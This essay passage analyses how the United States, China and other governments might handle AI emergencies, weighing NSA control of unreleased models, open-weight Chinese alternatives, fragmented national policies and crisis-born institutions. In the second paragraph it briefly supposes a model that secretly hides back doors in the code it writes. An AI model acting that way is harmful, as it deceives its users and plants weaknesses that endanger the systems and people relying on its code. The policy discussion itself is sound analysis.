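People who expect the United States and a handful of companies to control the response can point to most of what happened in 2026, starting with the June directive. The NSA has held back unreleased models, and it appears to have persuaded, without a new law, three rival companies to suspend research. Froman considers it settled after June that the government, not the companies, will decide whether a model is too dangerous.

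That describes American models on American servers well, but not Chinese ones. If a Chinese company's model began hiding back doors in its code, Washington could not switch it off, and Beijing might be the only government that knew. There would then be two backstops, each with its own list of friendly governments. Chinese laboratories that found weaknesses in cryptography would presumably tell Beijing first, so Washington and Beijing might each know about weaknesses that the other did not.

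A second supplier gives countries another place to get help, but it also makes harm harder to prevent. A country that Washington refused could ask Beijing for a model to test its banks, which weakens the chokepoint that Froman describes. But keeping a dangerous ability from spreading requires every developer that has it to cooperate. This problem doesn't arise with dollars, because China cannot issue them.

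Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, weaken central control further. The Chinese alternatives that Froman mentions are open-weight, so neither government can recall them. But they would be useful in the third kind of emergency, since a European bank could use them to search its own systems for flaws without asking permission. They are most dangerous in the second kind, where everyone already has the weights.

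The value of American control therefore depends on the size of the lead over open models. If open models take a year to catch up, the United States can use that year to warn others and help them repair their systems. If it only keeps the model to itself, others will face the same danger a year later, unprepared. Restrictions could also shorten the lead. Raphael Kahan's report for the Israeli site ynet (2026) describes industry warnings that the proposed cryptography rules would make American companies less competitive against Chinese laboratories.

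### Fragmented national action

Others expect each country or bloc to look after itself. Froman thinks the world's AI systems could split into separate camps if governments choose independence from American models. According to a Chatham House essay on AI crises, geopolitical rivals cannot trust each other to limit military uses, and countries such as the United Kingdom put growth and innovation ahead of regulation. Governments have also set different deadlines for replacing old cryptography, which fits this view.

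The December warning also provides some evidence against it. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies urged a faster transition. Their timetables varied, but they agreed on the remedy. However, these countries are close allies, and agreeing was easy because each protects itself by upgrading. Cooperating over stolen model weights would be less comfortable, because governments would have to admit what they had lost.

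### A crisis that produces common institutions

The Chatham House essay argues that a disaster can do more, because crises weaken vetoes and speed up government decisions, making cooperation possible where it was not before. Chernobyl led to international rules on nuclear safety and openness, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital requirements for banks, although experts had understood both dangers for years. Similarly, the Fed's permanent swap lines came out of the 2008 crisis, and governments rewrote the WHO's IHR after SARS.

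COVID-19 is a counterexample. It killed far more people than SARS or Chernobyl, yet the Pandemic Agreement still lacks its central annex, and the United States has left the WHO. Chatham House itself warns that although a crisis reliably produces new rules, they may not be good ones, particularly if nobody has prepared.

How countries respond would probably depend on the kind of emergency. In a market panic, central banks already know how to work together and could extend their existing arrangements. The cryptography scare, which did little direct harm, quickly led to plans for more secrecy and more NSA control, but not to a new international body. If a developer switched off its dangerous model in time, common institutions might even become less likely, because the home government could argue that it had managed well without them.
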